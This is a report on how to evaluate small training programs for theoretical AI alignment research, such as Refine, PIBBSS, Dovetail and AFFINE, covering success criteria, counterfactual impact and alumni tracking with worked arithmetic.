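# Evaluating small training programs for theoretical AI alignment research

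## What theoretical alignment training programs do and why their results are hard to judge

Alignment research is about making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Much of it is experimental, with researchers training a model, changing something and measuring how its behaviour shifts. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on argument, definition and proof, and its less mathematical part is usually called "conceptual research". In the branch called agent foundations, researchers look for mathematical accounts of agents, goals and world models. An agent is roughly a system that acts to bring something about, and a world model is whatever inside the agent represents its surroundings.

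Since 2022, a few small programs have trained people to do theoretical alignment research, in groups of four to thirty and mostly for one to three months. When a program ends, its organizers and funders have to decide whether to run it again. That decision is hard to make well, partly because of the nature of the research.

### An example: the agent structure problem

Alex Altair, who leads a small research group called Dovetail, works on the agent structure problem, the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent is probably built like one. For example, two chess programs could play equally good moves even though one represents the board, looks ahead and picks the line it rates highest, while the other looks up its move in an enormous table that lists a strong reply to every position. Only the first has the parts people usually have in mind when they speak of an agent: a model of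 the situation, a goal, and a search for actions that reach it. If the conjecture is right, systems like the table are rare exceptions, and goal-directed behaviour is good evidence that a system has these parts.

According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, an answer would be useful whether the conjecture is true or false. Developers train a machine-learning system until it reaches some level of performance, which they can measure from outside. If the conjecture is mostly true, that measurement also bounds how agentic the system is, which matters a good deal if agents are the more dangerous kind of AI. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and people could try to build those on purpose.

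Nobody can settle the matter yet, because "agent-like behaviour" and "agent-like structure" have no agreed definitions, and finding them is a large part of the work. A fellow could spend three months on a candidate definition, prove a theorem about it, and still not convince other researchers that the definition describes anything in a real AI system.

Researchers have made more progress on a related question. Richens and colleagues proved that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. The call for fellows in Dovetail (2025) suggests looking for a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result. Dovetail has since announced that Santiago Cifuentes, a member of the cohort that followed, extended the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part. Anyone who knows the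 mathematics can check such proofs, but it takes judgement to decide whether the assumed goals resemble what real systems pursue.

### What the programs offer

A typical program gives its fellows money to live on, a mentor, peers and a deadline. People who start alone tend to lack all of these. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes newcomers who get no feedback because they know nobody in the field. The Alignment Forum, a moderated forum for alignment research linked to the wider discussion site LessWrong, offered them almost no feedback, although readers of both sites can vote on posts. Mentors are also scarce, and those with their own research agenda tend to pass on their view of the problem.

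Conjecture, an AI company in London, built a program called Refine around that last worry. It ran from August to October 2022 with five participants. Conjecture covered their stipends, travel and housing with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Participants spent two weeks reading and debating, then ten weeks proposing ideas, hearing objections from a generalist mentor and writing up the ideas that survived. Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically new agendas, and Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores the cohort at zero out of five on that aim.

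The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship recruits researchers from other sciences, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and physics, and pairs them with alignment mentors. The first round ran for 12 weeks in summer 2022, with 14 mentors and 20 fellows, who received a stipend of $3,000 a month. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) but keeps the old name for the fellowship. It reports over 73 alumni and advertises a round for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 (PIBBSS, 2026).

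Dovetail works only on agent foundations. Its first cohort had four fellows. For the 2025 round, Altair and his colleague Alfred Harwood had a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. They offered ten-week fellowships at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 for ten weeks, with an extension to a full year for some fellows.

AFFINE is the newest of the four programs and the least like a job. Thirty participants spent 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, with free room and board. AFFINE's call for applications described a month of learning and debate, with no attempt at novel research. Mentors gave talks, but participants did most of the teaching, and an app let them mark the topics they were willing to explain. The organisers concede that they cannot measure the outcome they most wanted.

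Three larger programs are useful comparisons because they have published evidence that the small programs lack. MATS places people with mentors who already have a research agenda, which Conjecture likened to an accelerated PhD. By Conjecture's account, AI Safety Camp had moved to much the same model by 2022. BlueDot Impact developed around a course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Conjecture classed as educating people rather than producing research. None of the three has quite the aim that Refine or AFFINE had, so a success rate at MATS doesn't apply to a program for theorists. When a reader of Conjecture's retrospective asked for statistics from programs that train conceptual researchers, Refine's organiser knew of none but guessed that MATS might have some.

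### An invented program for the arithmetic

Figures from real programs are incomplete, so this report uses an invented program for its calculations. The program takes 10 fellows from 120 applicants, runs for six months and costs $300,000. It therefore accepts one applicant in twelve and spends $30,000 on each fellow, or $5,000 per fellow per month. Ten of the rejected applicants are near misses, meaning that their scores fell just below the admission cutoff.

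The example program is hypothetical, but its price is plausible. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), an appeal for funds, puts the cost of preparing and running the seminar at $179,520. That budget comes to about $6,000 for each of the thirty people who attended the one-month seminar, excluding their stipends, which depended on further fundraising. In 2022, PIBBSS would have needed about $180,000 for stipends alone if all 20 fellows had drawn the full amount for three months.

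### From money to an effect on AI risk

A program's theory of change is its stated account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. The details vary, but in all four cases the account can be laid out as a chain:

money → output → outcome → effect on AI risk

Outputs are what a program or fellow produces directly, such as posts, papers and talks. Outcomes are later changes in people or in the field, such as a new career or a result that others build on. Programs differ in which results they aim for. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2023 round describes the fellowship as "centrally a talent intervention", which emphasises outcomes in people, whereas Refine's organiser wanted new research directions as well as new researchers.

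Counting output on a program's last day can miss progress, because research often takes longer than the program and fellows may not have written up what they found. Dovetail estimates that a new fellow needs about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts apply to the research problems. That leaves four weeks of a ten-week term, and Dovetail expects results to take longer than the term. It still asks for a write-up at the end, as good practice. AFFINE's organisers did not expect promising research from their month-long program, or even from the year-long fellowship they hoped to add to it. PIBBSS judged afterwards that at least 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress, but that too little of it was in a form other people could read by the end of the summer. The organisers suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame, because they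 drew fellows towards papers, which are slow to produce, and away from forum posts.

Outcomes take years to appear. The PIBBSS organisers had feared that people from distant fields would not commit to alignment long term. After one round they saw no sign of this, but said it was largely too early to tell. The organisers may choose several more cohorts before other researchers have either built on a fellow's idea or dropped it.

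It is also hard to judge whether a program's output leads to good outcomes, because researchers have no agreed test of progress. People in the field call it pre-paradigmatic, a term that comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that researchers in such a field have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods with which to make progress. The problems in Dovetail's *Our research agenda* accordingly lack "well-defined success criteria". Altair adds in *About this wiki* that there are very few statements about agent foundations that most researchers would accept without modification. So an evaluator who wants to know whether a fellow's definition of "agent" is good has to ask another theorist, who probably prefers a different definition.

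AFFINE's organisers argue that newcomers drift towards tractable but less important problems because status and funding favour work that outsiders can recognise, and most programs want something finished within months. This seems plausible to me as a description of the incentives, but the organisers of a program that was achieving nothing could make the same argument. It is a reason to be careful about judging programs by their visible output, but it gives no independent evidence that they also produce results that are harder to see.

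Success is also likely to be very uneven. PIBBSS suspects much of its value comes from "hits", such as a senior scholar who takes up alignment because of the fellowship. Suppose each of the 10 fellows in the example program has, independently, a 5% chance of one day producing work that the field builds on for years. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Doubling each fellow's chance to 10% would make the program twice as good, but the chance of no successes would still be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Whether a cohort produces one such success is therefore only weak evidence of a program's quality.

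A program can look successful even if its funding changed very little, because some applicants were already heading into the field. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the program's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Of Refine's five participants, two were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it. Some of them might well have become alignment researchers without Refine. PIBBSS recruits people further from the field, and its organisers believed that the 2022 round had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of the 20 fellows, because many of them had little or no previous exposure to alignment. Little prior exposure does make a large impact more likely, but the figure of 12 is the organisers' own estimate, and nobody observed how those fellows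 would have spent the summer without the program.

The link between a program's outcomes and AI risk is the hardest to inspect. Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* grants that it is very difficult to see how papers on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would change what programmers at OpenAI type, and attributes this to people looking for too direct a connection. Dovetail's research agenda describes less direct ones. The arguments that powerful AI threatens human existence are so far conceptual, and if researchers could turn parts of them into theorems, more machine-learning engineers might accept them and regulators would have a stronger justification for acting. Mathematics might also show which general designs are safe, though Dovetail considers it a separate bet that anyone could apply such conclusions to the systems society actually builds. AFFINE's alumni might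 also help without proving theorems, by explaining the problem to governments or founding organisations. An evaluator of a ten-person program can't observe any of these effects and has to accept or reject the claims about them based on the arguments.

### Three questions that get confused

Evaluating a program means answering three separate questions: whether the fellows did well, whether the program caused their success, and whether it was worth the money. People can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

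Suppose that two years after the example program ends, four of its 10 fellows hold jobs in theoretical alignment research. Suppose also, though no one could know this for certain, that three of the four would have found such jobs anyway. The fellows did well, but the program added only one researcher, at a cost of $300,000. Crediting it with all four would wrongly put the cost at $75,000 each. Whether one researcher is worth $300,000 depends on how good the researcher is and on what else the money could have bought, such as a few years' salary for a theorist who has already proved able. Conversely, a biologist who had never heard of alignment and now spends one day a week on it has a modest record, but the program may be responsible for all of it.

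Much of what programs publish shows only whether their fellows did well. The 2026 PIBBSS advertisement lists past fellows who went on to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard. But the fellowship is aimed at people who have a doctorate or are close to one, and some of them would have reached similar places without it. Participants' praise is even weaker evidence. All five Refine participants said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend the program, even though its organiser concluded that it had missed its target.

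Mentoring fellows also takes experienced researchers' time away from their own work, and program budgets may not count that time. PIBBSS asked its mentors about this in 2022, and eight of the ten who answered said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. There were 14 mentors, so the response rate was 71% if the survey went to all of them. If the other four all thought their time would have been better spent elsewhere, the favourable share would fall from 80% to 57%.

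## Deciding in advance what would count as success

Adam Shimi, who ran Refine at Conjecture, announced his aim for the program before it started and scored the cohort against that aim a few weeks after it ended. Others have since disputed the score, but they mostly accept his facts and object to his criterion. This shows how much an evaluation depends on the criterion chosen.

### Refine's target and its score

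Shimi wanted more conceptual researchers with their own, radically different agendas, like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano or Vanessa Kosoy. Conjecture's plan of July 2022 gives two reasons. No existing approach looked likely to yield a full solution, and Shimi argued that many important discoveries in the history of science came from evidence found through several different approaches rather than from a single genius. On that view, another good researcher on an existing approach adds less than someone with a new approach.

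The plan also settled part of the evaluation. Five established researchers (Steve Byrnes, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth) had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Repeating and enlarging Refine would become one of Conjecture's priorities if it succeeded; otherwise Conjecture would learn what it could and try something else. But the plan did not specify how many successes would be enough or define "radically different". Shimi later explained that he had made the aim concrete by looking for relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox minds. That description helps an organiser choose applicants, but not decide whether the agendas they produce are new.

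Conjecture published his assessment on 24 November 2022. Two of the five participants were pursuing research bets, meaning ideas promising enough to try out for a few months, but these were close to established approaches. A third was still developing a bet, and a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which is work that helps other people do research. The fifth felt they needed more training before working directly on alignment. Nobody had a radically different agenda, so the result was zero out of five.

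Shimi also listed several benefits of the program, which didn't change the score because they weren't the target. According to Conjecture, the participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. They became more productive, some at writing and others at developing ideas, and they met many alignment researchers. Several researchers told him that participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. The participants unanimously recommended the program, and he expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

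The evidence about the deep model is weaker than it sounds. Shimi notes that some participants were already working in alignment and that some of the researchers' feedback was negative. He gave the positive comments extra weight because people in the field are generally so critical. That may be fair, but he chose the weighting after seeing the comments, and his retrospective doesn't report what the five judges in the plan concluded.

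A specific target did let him look for specific mistakes. He had advertised on websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and the applicants were alike in many ways. No linguist or sociologist was going to turn up without targeted outreach. (PIBBSS, he adds, had trouble with the social sciences too.)

He also thought he should have selected more strongly for participants with four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating their own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and update. Most participants did well on these, but each had at least one trait that needed work.

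The third problem was the curriculum. Participants spent most of their time discussing two of the program's theoretical themes and getting feedback on ideas. Shimi would now start with explicit exercises, such as building a theory of change, survey existing research, and have participants look for flaws in models of alignment early on. A mentor would then spend less effort translating each idea into something relevant to alignment. If he had measured Refine by posts or recommendations, he would have had little reason to look for any of these faults.

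Shimi then came to doubt the target itself, because a program that trains people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what concretely needs doing to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could be sensible if there were plenty of time or if he had no plan of his own, but he was already pursuing one with Conjecture's epistemology team, a group that studies how alignment research makes progress. MATS was also training more conceptual researchers by then. He gave these as reasons for not planning another cohort, along with the extra effort that a properly aimed Refine would take. Most of those reasons would still have applied if the score had been two or three out of five, so an outsider can infer little from the closure about how bad the result was.

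### The same five people under four criteria

In May 2024 a commenter on LessWrong called it a bit harsh to judge Refine solely by whether it produced new research directions. The commenter argued that even a program that does everything right will rarely produce one, and that the most common kind of success will be a variation on an existing approach. Another commenter proposed asking instead whether established alignment thinkers judge that the participants are well on the way to promising new directions. The signs would be resourcefulness, an ability to generate ideas and discard bad ones, and a willingness to face the hard parts of the problem. Both commenters thought that Refine had been too short.

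The table applies four possible criteria to the cohort as Shimi described it in November 2022.

| Participant's situation | New agenda | Continued research | Understanding of the problem | Useful work of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet close to an established approach | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bet close to an established approach | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Still building a bet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
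| Field-building | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs more training | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total out of five | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Some of these entries could be scored differently. A strict judge might not count the third participant as doing research until the bet was finished, which would reduce the second total to two, while a more generous judge might count the fifth participant's writing during the program as useful work. The column on understanding relies on Shimi's statement that everyone learned a deep model of the problem, and it doesn't show how much of that model each person already had on arrival. Still, an organiser who chose the criterion after seeing the results could report anything from complete failure to complete success without saying anything false.

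The first commenter is right that new agendas are rare, which is a good reason not to demand one from five people after three months, but a weaker reason to change the aim. If a variation on an established approach is good enough, a funder could reasonably ask why the money shouldn't go to MATS. The second commenter's bar avoids this problem by keeping the aim and using an earlier sign of progress towards it. However, this bar works only if established thinkers can recognise a promising person before there is a promising agenda to look at.

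Refine also gave its applicants a more modest goal, which was to narrow in on a research bet worth funding for another six months or so by the end of the program. Two participants may have met that standard without adding anything to Shimi's score. A program can have an ambitious long-run aim and a modest aim for its first three months, but the organiser has to say which one they will use to decide the program's future.

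### AFFINE's case against judging by output

AFFINE's organisers reject output as a measure of success for programs like theirs. They argue that in a field without settled concepts, researchers can produce recognisable results quickly and reliably only by accepting somebody's framing too early and solving the problems that framing makes solvable. They blame incentives for drawing newcomers to tractable problems, and they wanted participants to keep the whole problem in mind without worrying about producing results.

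This was difficult because participants suspected they would be judged on output anyway, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant, commenting on the LessWrong copy of AFFINE's retrospective, describes a compulsory session halfway through the month where the organisers said that far too much effort was going into presentable output and told everyone to stop. By the organisers' account, stating the goal outright finally worked. They wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing that anyone could get far with in a month.

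The participants had some reason to suspect that they were being assessed. AFFINE's call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, had said that about ten of them would continue into a year-long fellowship if funding could be found. The organisers would choose these ten partly by how well they collaborated with the others.

The organisers most wanted participants to be free to think without regard to output, but they can't measure that freedom. They believe participants eventually had it, and cite the number of whiteboards that participants filled and refilled instead of writing papers. The whiteboards suggest that people spent their time talking about ideas, but don't show whether anyone came to understand alignment better.

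AFFINE also published survey results, while insisting that the numbers don't matter. On average, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6. A month after it ended, they were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from it and would consider asking an average of more than ten for a small favour, such as reviewing a post. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and its effect on their mental state at 8.1.

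The retrospective doesn't give the number of people who answered. The 8.6 rating comes closest to the seminar's purpose, but it measures how much participants thought their model had changed, and a month of persuasive but mistaken teaching could produce the same rating. The figure for long-term productivity is a forecast, since only a month had passed. The number of contacts is more useful because participants were reporting something they had done, and the organisers had said beforehand that they wanted a network that would keep collaborating after the month.

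### What could still show that AFFINE had failed?

If AFFINE's argument is right, early output can't be used to measure the program's success, but other evidence could still count against it. When raising money, the organisers accepted that promising research was unlikely, but said it would be a "disappointing failure" to produce no promising people with a deep understanding of the alignment problem. AFFINE has not published a way to tell whether this has happened.

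Understanding is easier to test than originality. The seminar listed topics to learn, and participants were supposed to consolidate each one by teaching it. An evaluator could record a participant explaining the same topic at the beginning and end of the month, then ask an outside theorist to compare the recordings without knowing which came first. At a minimum, AFFINE's alumni should be able to state the basic case for why alignment might be hard and answer the usual objections. If they couldn't, the seminar would have failed by its own standards. Lucius Bushnaq, who later mentored at the seminar, wrote in a comment on the appeal that MATS graduates often seem not to have heard even that basic case.

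An evaluator could also look at which problems alumni choose. If AFFINE is right, people who have had a month free of deadlines will be more willing to take on fundamental questions. If, a year later, most alumni who went into research are working on the tractable problems that worry the organisers, the month did not have the effect the organisers wanted. They could reply that funding and status drew people back to those problems. That may be true, but it would be a reason to offer a longer fellowship rather than repeat the one-month seminar unchanged.

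Not having to produce output might even make it easier for participants to avoid the hard problem. Johannes Mayer, another future mentor, commented on the appeal that when he tried to teach alignment research, his main difficulty was getting people to try seriously at all. Some drifted to easier problems, as AFFINE's organisers fear, but others retreated into reading and mathematics, where it was at least clear how to proceed. Mateusz Bagiński, who was responsible for designing the program, replied that the organisers knew about this and would put a lot of effort into teaching research skills, though they didn't expect most people to acquire them. That seems realistic, but it leaves open how many would need to acquire them for the program to count as a success. Full whiteboards wouldn't be evidence of progress either, because participants could fill them with mathematics while avoiding the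 hard problem.

Finally, a program should say in advance when it expects results. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the appeal and wrote that learning to approach the problem probably takes multiple years, with feedback that is "sparse but non-zero". If he is right, one year is too soon to judge alumni by their results. But if, after five years, several cohorts have produced nothing that other theorists use, the difficulty of the problem is no longer a sufficient defence, because a useless program could offer the same one. AFFINE has not named a year in which it would expect results.

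Benson-Tilsen also suggested a way to ask for output without rewarding easy problems. The original plan included presentations by participants, and he warned that these could lead to Goodharting, which means pursuing a measure at the expense of what it was meant to measure. He proposed giving full credit for presenting a basic question that the speaker had kept returning to and explaining why the obvious answers are unsatisfying. A participant can do that within a month without solving anything, and a listener can tell a good presentation from a bad one.

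AFFINE's account shows why organisers should decide early what counts as success. Several participants wanted to work in governance or public communication, which the organisers at first considered "a bit of a bug" in a theory seminar. They later decided it was a benefit, after these participants told them that AFFINE had been much more useful to them than events about governance. The appeal had already listed explaining the issue to governments among its three goals, so this change was not simply an excuse made up afterwards. But the organisers had evidently not decided in advance whether a well-informed policy adviser counted as a success.

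AFFINE has a chance to decide what would count as success before its second seminar, which a later funding request schedules for January. The next steps listed in that request include following up with participants and writing a better theory of change.

### How to write the criterion

A usable success criterion specifies a result, a threshold, a date, a judge and a consequence. Organisers should write down all five before applications open. Refine's criterion included a result, a rough date and a list of judges, but no threshold and only a loose consequence, while AFFINE's included little beyond a result.

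The organisers should word the intended result so that two strangers would apply it in the same way. "Radically different agenda" is too vague, because almost any idea resembles an earlier one at some level of description. "A written research plan whose central question none of the judges can assign to an existing agenda" is narrower and clumsier, but people can use it. The organisers should also record why they think the result matters. If they later change their minds, as Shimi did, the record will help them tell whether the program missed its target or had the wrong one.

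A threshold is useful only if a good program would usually reach it and a poor one usually would not. Events as rare as a new research agenda are therefore unsuitable thresholds for a single small cohort. The organisers can count such an event heavily if it happens, but they shouldn't require it.

Outcomes appear too late to inform the decision about the next cohort, so the simplest solution is to set two dates, one to check for an early sign of progress and a later one to check the result.

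The judges should be people who don't run the program and have agreed in advance to serve. Refine's plan was good in this respect. The organisers should also promise to publish the verdicts, including unfavourable ones, because otherwise readers see only the organisers' summary.

The organisers have to say in advance what score would make them close the program. Without that commitment, they tend to respond to a bad score by listing lessons and running another cohort. The report should also include unplanned benefits, such as AFFINE's effect on governance people. These can become part of the criterion for the next round, but they shouldn't raise the score for this one.

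All this evaluation could harm the program, as both Shimi and AFFINE's organisers feared. Shimi's solution was to evaluate applicants during selection, evaluate the program after it ended, and think only about helping participants in between. Keeping individual marks from anyone who awards grants or writes references would also help. Fellows would then know what the program has to achieve without their own prospects depending on the marks.

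### A criterion for the example program

Suppose the example program, which has 10 fellows and runs for six months on $300,000, aims to produce theorists who can find and pursue their own problems. Its organisers might publish the following before opening applications.

| | Early check | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The fellow explains the alignment problem better at the end than at the start | The fellow spends at least half their working time on theoretical alignment research, and has written up a problem or result of their own that deserves a month of another researcher's time |
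| Threshold | 8 of 10 fellows | 3 of 10 fellows |
| Date | One month after the program ends | Two years after the program ends |
| Judges | Three outside theorists, by majority | The same three, or substitutes named in advance |
| If the program misses it | No second cohort until the organisers have changed the selection or the curriculum | The program closes |

For the early check, each fellow writes two pages in the first week and two more in the last, on a basic question and why the obvious answers to it fail. The judges see each pair in random order and choose the better piece. Judges who were only guessing would prefer the later piece for at least eight of the ten fellows about 5% of the time. The comparison also avoids a problem with Refine's evidence, because fellows get no credit for deep understanding they already had when they arrived. The results could be misleading if fellows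 had merely picked up the judges' favourite vocabulary, so at least one judge should be someone who disagrees with the program's approach.

The threshold for the final check is a compromise between closing a good program and keeping a weak one. Suppose each fellow has the same chance of success, independently of the others. If that chance is 50%, the program gets three or more successes about 95% of the time. At 10%, it does so only about 7% of the time. The rule is less reliable in between. At 30%, the program would pass about 62% of the time and close otherwise. Organisers who think 30% is good enough could lower the threshold to two, which such a program would reach about 85% of the time, but a program at 10% would then stay open about 26% of the time. If the program costs $300,000, three successes cost $100,000 each and two cost $150,000 each. The cost per additional success is higher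 if some of these people would have succeeded without the program.

The organisers might add an exception, because one outstanding fellow could be worth more than three ordinary ones. The program would also pass if two researchers with no connection to it had each spent at least three months building on one fellow's idea. This makes a weak program somewhat more likely to survive by luck, but it also allows a success like Refine's to save a program that would otherwise close, without requiring one from every cohort.

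Before the program starts, the organisers should also ask the 10 near-miss applicants for permission to contact them in two years. If three of those ten also meet the standard for the final check, the fellows' three successes will look much less impressive.

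## Following what alumni do afterwards

The final check proposed for the example program requires knowing what ten people are doing two years after they leave, which takes a few days to find out. MATS has published counts of what its alumni do, but its survey reached fewer than half of them. The small theory programs have mostly named a few alumni who did well.

### A procedure for a small program

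The evaluator starts by listing everyone who began the program, including people who left early, attended part-time or wrote nothing. Leaving them out would raise the success rate, because people often drop out when things are going badly. The evaluator should also fix a closing date for answers. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to a 2024 alumni survey, or five people, were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), then corrected this to 1.4%. Two of the five had not completed the program in the period the survey covered, and two had answered after data collection closed, which left one. Readers could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two figures.

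The evaluator should choose the job categories before looking anyone up. A job title leaves out most of what matters for a theory program, so it helps to record the topic of each fellow's work separately from how they support themselves. The topic could be theoretical alignment research, other alignment research, other AI safety work such as governance or field-building, AI capabilities, or something else. The support could be an employer, a doctoral program, a grant, another fellowship, or savings and an unrelated job. Two people should assign the categories independently and report how often they disagreed. They should also record what each fellow was doing at the time of application, since otherwise a fellow who already worked in the field looks the same as one who entered it afterwards.

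Evaluators should time follow-ups from the end of each person's program, for example at 6, 18 and 48 months. At six months, many people are still finishing a project or applying for jobs. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 participants in its spring 2024 extension, a further period of funded research for some fellows, about five months after it ended. By 18 months, a first short grant has usually run out, so the evaluator can see whether the person has found a lasting way to continue the research. Four years is enough for many people to finish a doctorate and for other researchers to take up or ignore an idea, although by then the program is only one of many influences on a career.

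Without fixed dates, an evaluator ends up comparing people who have had very different amounts of time. MATS's 2024 survey covered four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, so some alumni had been out for two years and others for less than one. The same problem affects publications. In MATS (2026), an unsigned web analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 33% and 40% of respondents in the two newest groups had published since the program, compared with 70% and 75% in the two groups before. The newest groups had had less time, and the analysis also treats a blank answer as a "no". (Its job figures are best left alone, because the written summary gives a lower share working at AI safety organisations than the table does.)

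The evaluator can begin with public professional pages, such as personal sites, staff lists, LinkedIn profiles and publication records. These cover many people who ignore surveys, but they rarely show how someone divides their week. A survey of five or six questions can ask about hours, topic, income and the last thing the person wrote. Fellows are more likely to answer if the organisers asked them to agree to the survey when they accepted their places. The evaluator reports anyone still untraced in a separate row labelled "unknown".

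### How much the missing answers matter

The 2024 survey by MATS shows why that row is necessary. Only 72 of about 157 alumni replied, a response rate of 46%. Among those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if its aims are wrong), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Fifty-four percent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

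Adding the two main categories gives 78%, or about 56 people, which is the share MATS reported as doing alignment work. What this implies for all 157 depends on the 85 who didn't answer. If none of them was doing alignment work, the share is 56/157, or about 36%. If all of them were, it is 141/157, or about 90%. In general, with *N* alumni, *n* answers and *s* successes among the answers, the true share lies between

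*s*/*N* and (*s* + *N* − *n*)/*N*.

The gap between the two bounds is (*N* − *n*)/*N*, the share of people who didn't answer. The evaluator can narrow it only by finding more of those people or making an assumption about them. Rewording the questions or analysing the answers more cleverly can't narrow it.

Neither extreme is likely. Some of the 85 who didn't answer had surely stayed in the field, but people who have done well are probably more willing to tell a program about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. If the people who didn't answer stayed at half the rate of those who did, the overall figure would be about 57%. Tracing a random 20 of the 85 through public pages would be better than guessing, and would take perhaps a day. If 10 of the 20 were in alignment, the estimate for all alumni would be about 63%, give or take roughly ten percentage points, which is a range of about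 20 points instead of the original 54.

MATS seems to have gone further. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately researching where each one had ended up, since the survey was incomplete but the information was usually public. Later, when recruiting for its ninth program, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its call for summer 2026 also gives about 80%. If these figures come from tracing everyone, missing answers are a much smaller problem than in the survey.

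They still don't show a small improvement on 78%, because "AI safety/security" covers more jobs than alignment and control. The total number of people is also uncertain, since the earlier call refers to more than 450 researchers and the later one to 446 fellows.

### What LinkedIn profiles can show

Evaluators can also avoid low response rates by looking alumni up instead of surveying them. One dataset, compiled by hand from LinkedIn, covers 647 current participants and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. It probably dates from around the start of 2026, because a reader compared it with a total of 446 MATS alumni, the figure MATS gave when recruiting for summer 2026.

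In a preliminary analysis of the profiles the summer before, about 80% of the alumni appeared to be still working in AI safety. The compiler extracted the information with AI tools and decided case by case, without a formal definition, who counted as working in the field. The compiler offered the result only as a rough indication.

The profiles also miss many alumni, because a person appears only if they mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. The compiler estimated that the profiles represent between a third and a half of all alumni. For PIBBSS, the 31 profiles are at most about 42% of the 73 or more alumni it now reports. If the dataset covers half of all alumni, an 80% share among those found means the overall share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If it covers a third, the range is 27% to 93%, which is wider than the range from the MATS survey even though the dataset includes nine times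 as many people.

People who leave AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profiles because it means little to a new employer. One reader suggested that senior researchers may also drop it, to avoid messages from strangers, but thought this was less common. If people who leave do drop it more often, the 80% figure is probably too high. The similar figure that MATS reports for its alumni gives limited reassurance, because about a third of the profiles belong to MATS alumni.

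LinkedIn is better at showing the order of events in a career. Of the 647 people, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one that brought them into the dataset, including three of the 31 from PIBBSS. The compiler thought this looked inefficient, but some readers replied that a career change may take two fellowships. Both could be right about different people. At six months, a second fellowship is a reasonable next step and belongs in its own category. Someone still moving between fellowships at 18 months has stayed in the field but hasn't found a stable way to do the work.

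None of this gives a retention rate for theorists. The dataset doesn't separate theory from other AI safety work, and even if every PIBBSS profile were carefully labeled, 31 people from an interdisciplinary program would be weak evidence about a program devoted to agent foundations.

### What PIBBSS and Refine have reported

PIBBSS has published retrospectives on its 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds, which together had 50 fellows. All three describe fellows' later careers but don't report how many fellows had each career outcome.

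After the first round, PIBBSS judged that at least 11 to 15 of the 20 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and expected some of them to keep contributing. It reported that some had changed career or research direction, some had taken jobs, and some had become active in field-building, but it didn't say how many had done each. Three were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists, and the round had produced three to five long-term collaborations between fellows and mentors.

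The 2023 round had 18 fellows, and PIBBSS was "positively surprised" by how many showed a lasting commitment to work on AI risk. It believed that more of them had moved into the field because of the fellowship than in 2022. Fellows went on to teach university courses on AI safety, enter the Astra fellowship, join organisations such as Apart, and become research affiliates of PIBBSS itself. Affiliates should be counted separately, since a program can raise its own placement rate by hiring its alumni. An affiliate position may still be a very good outcome, particularly in a field with few posts for theorists, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the program wanted to support the person's work.

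For 2024, PIBBSS listed 12 projects and highlighted six fellows. For three of the six it described a change of career, position or field:

- Agustín Martínez Suñé, who worked on safety guarantees for AI agents, received a postdoctoral offer, which an appendix calls informal.
- Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research into AI safety.
- Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, took up singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, and might later supervise doctoral students in AI safety.

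According to the retrospective, a fourth fellow, Aron Vallinder, did solid work along a path he was already on. So at least three of the 12 fellows changed direction. The retrospective gives no figure for the rest, although PIBBSS offers funders a fuller version.

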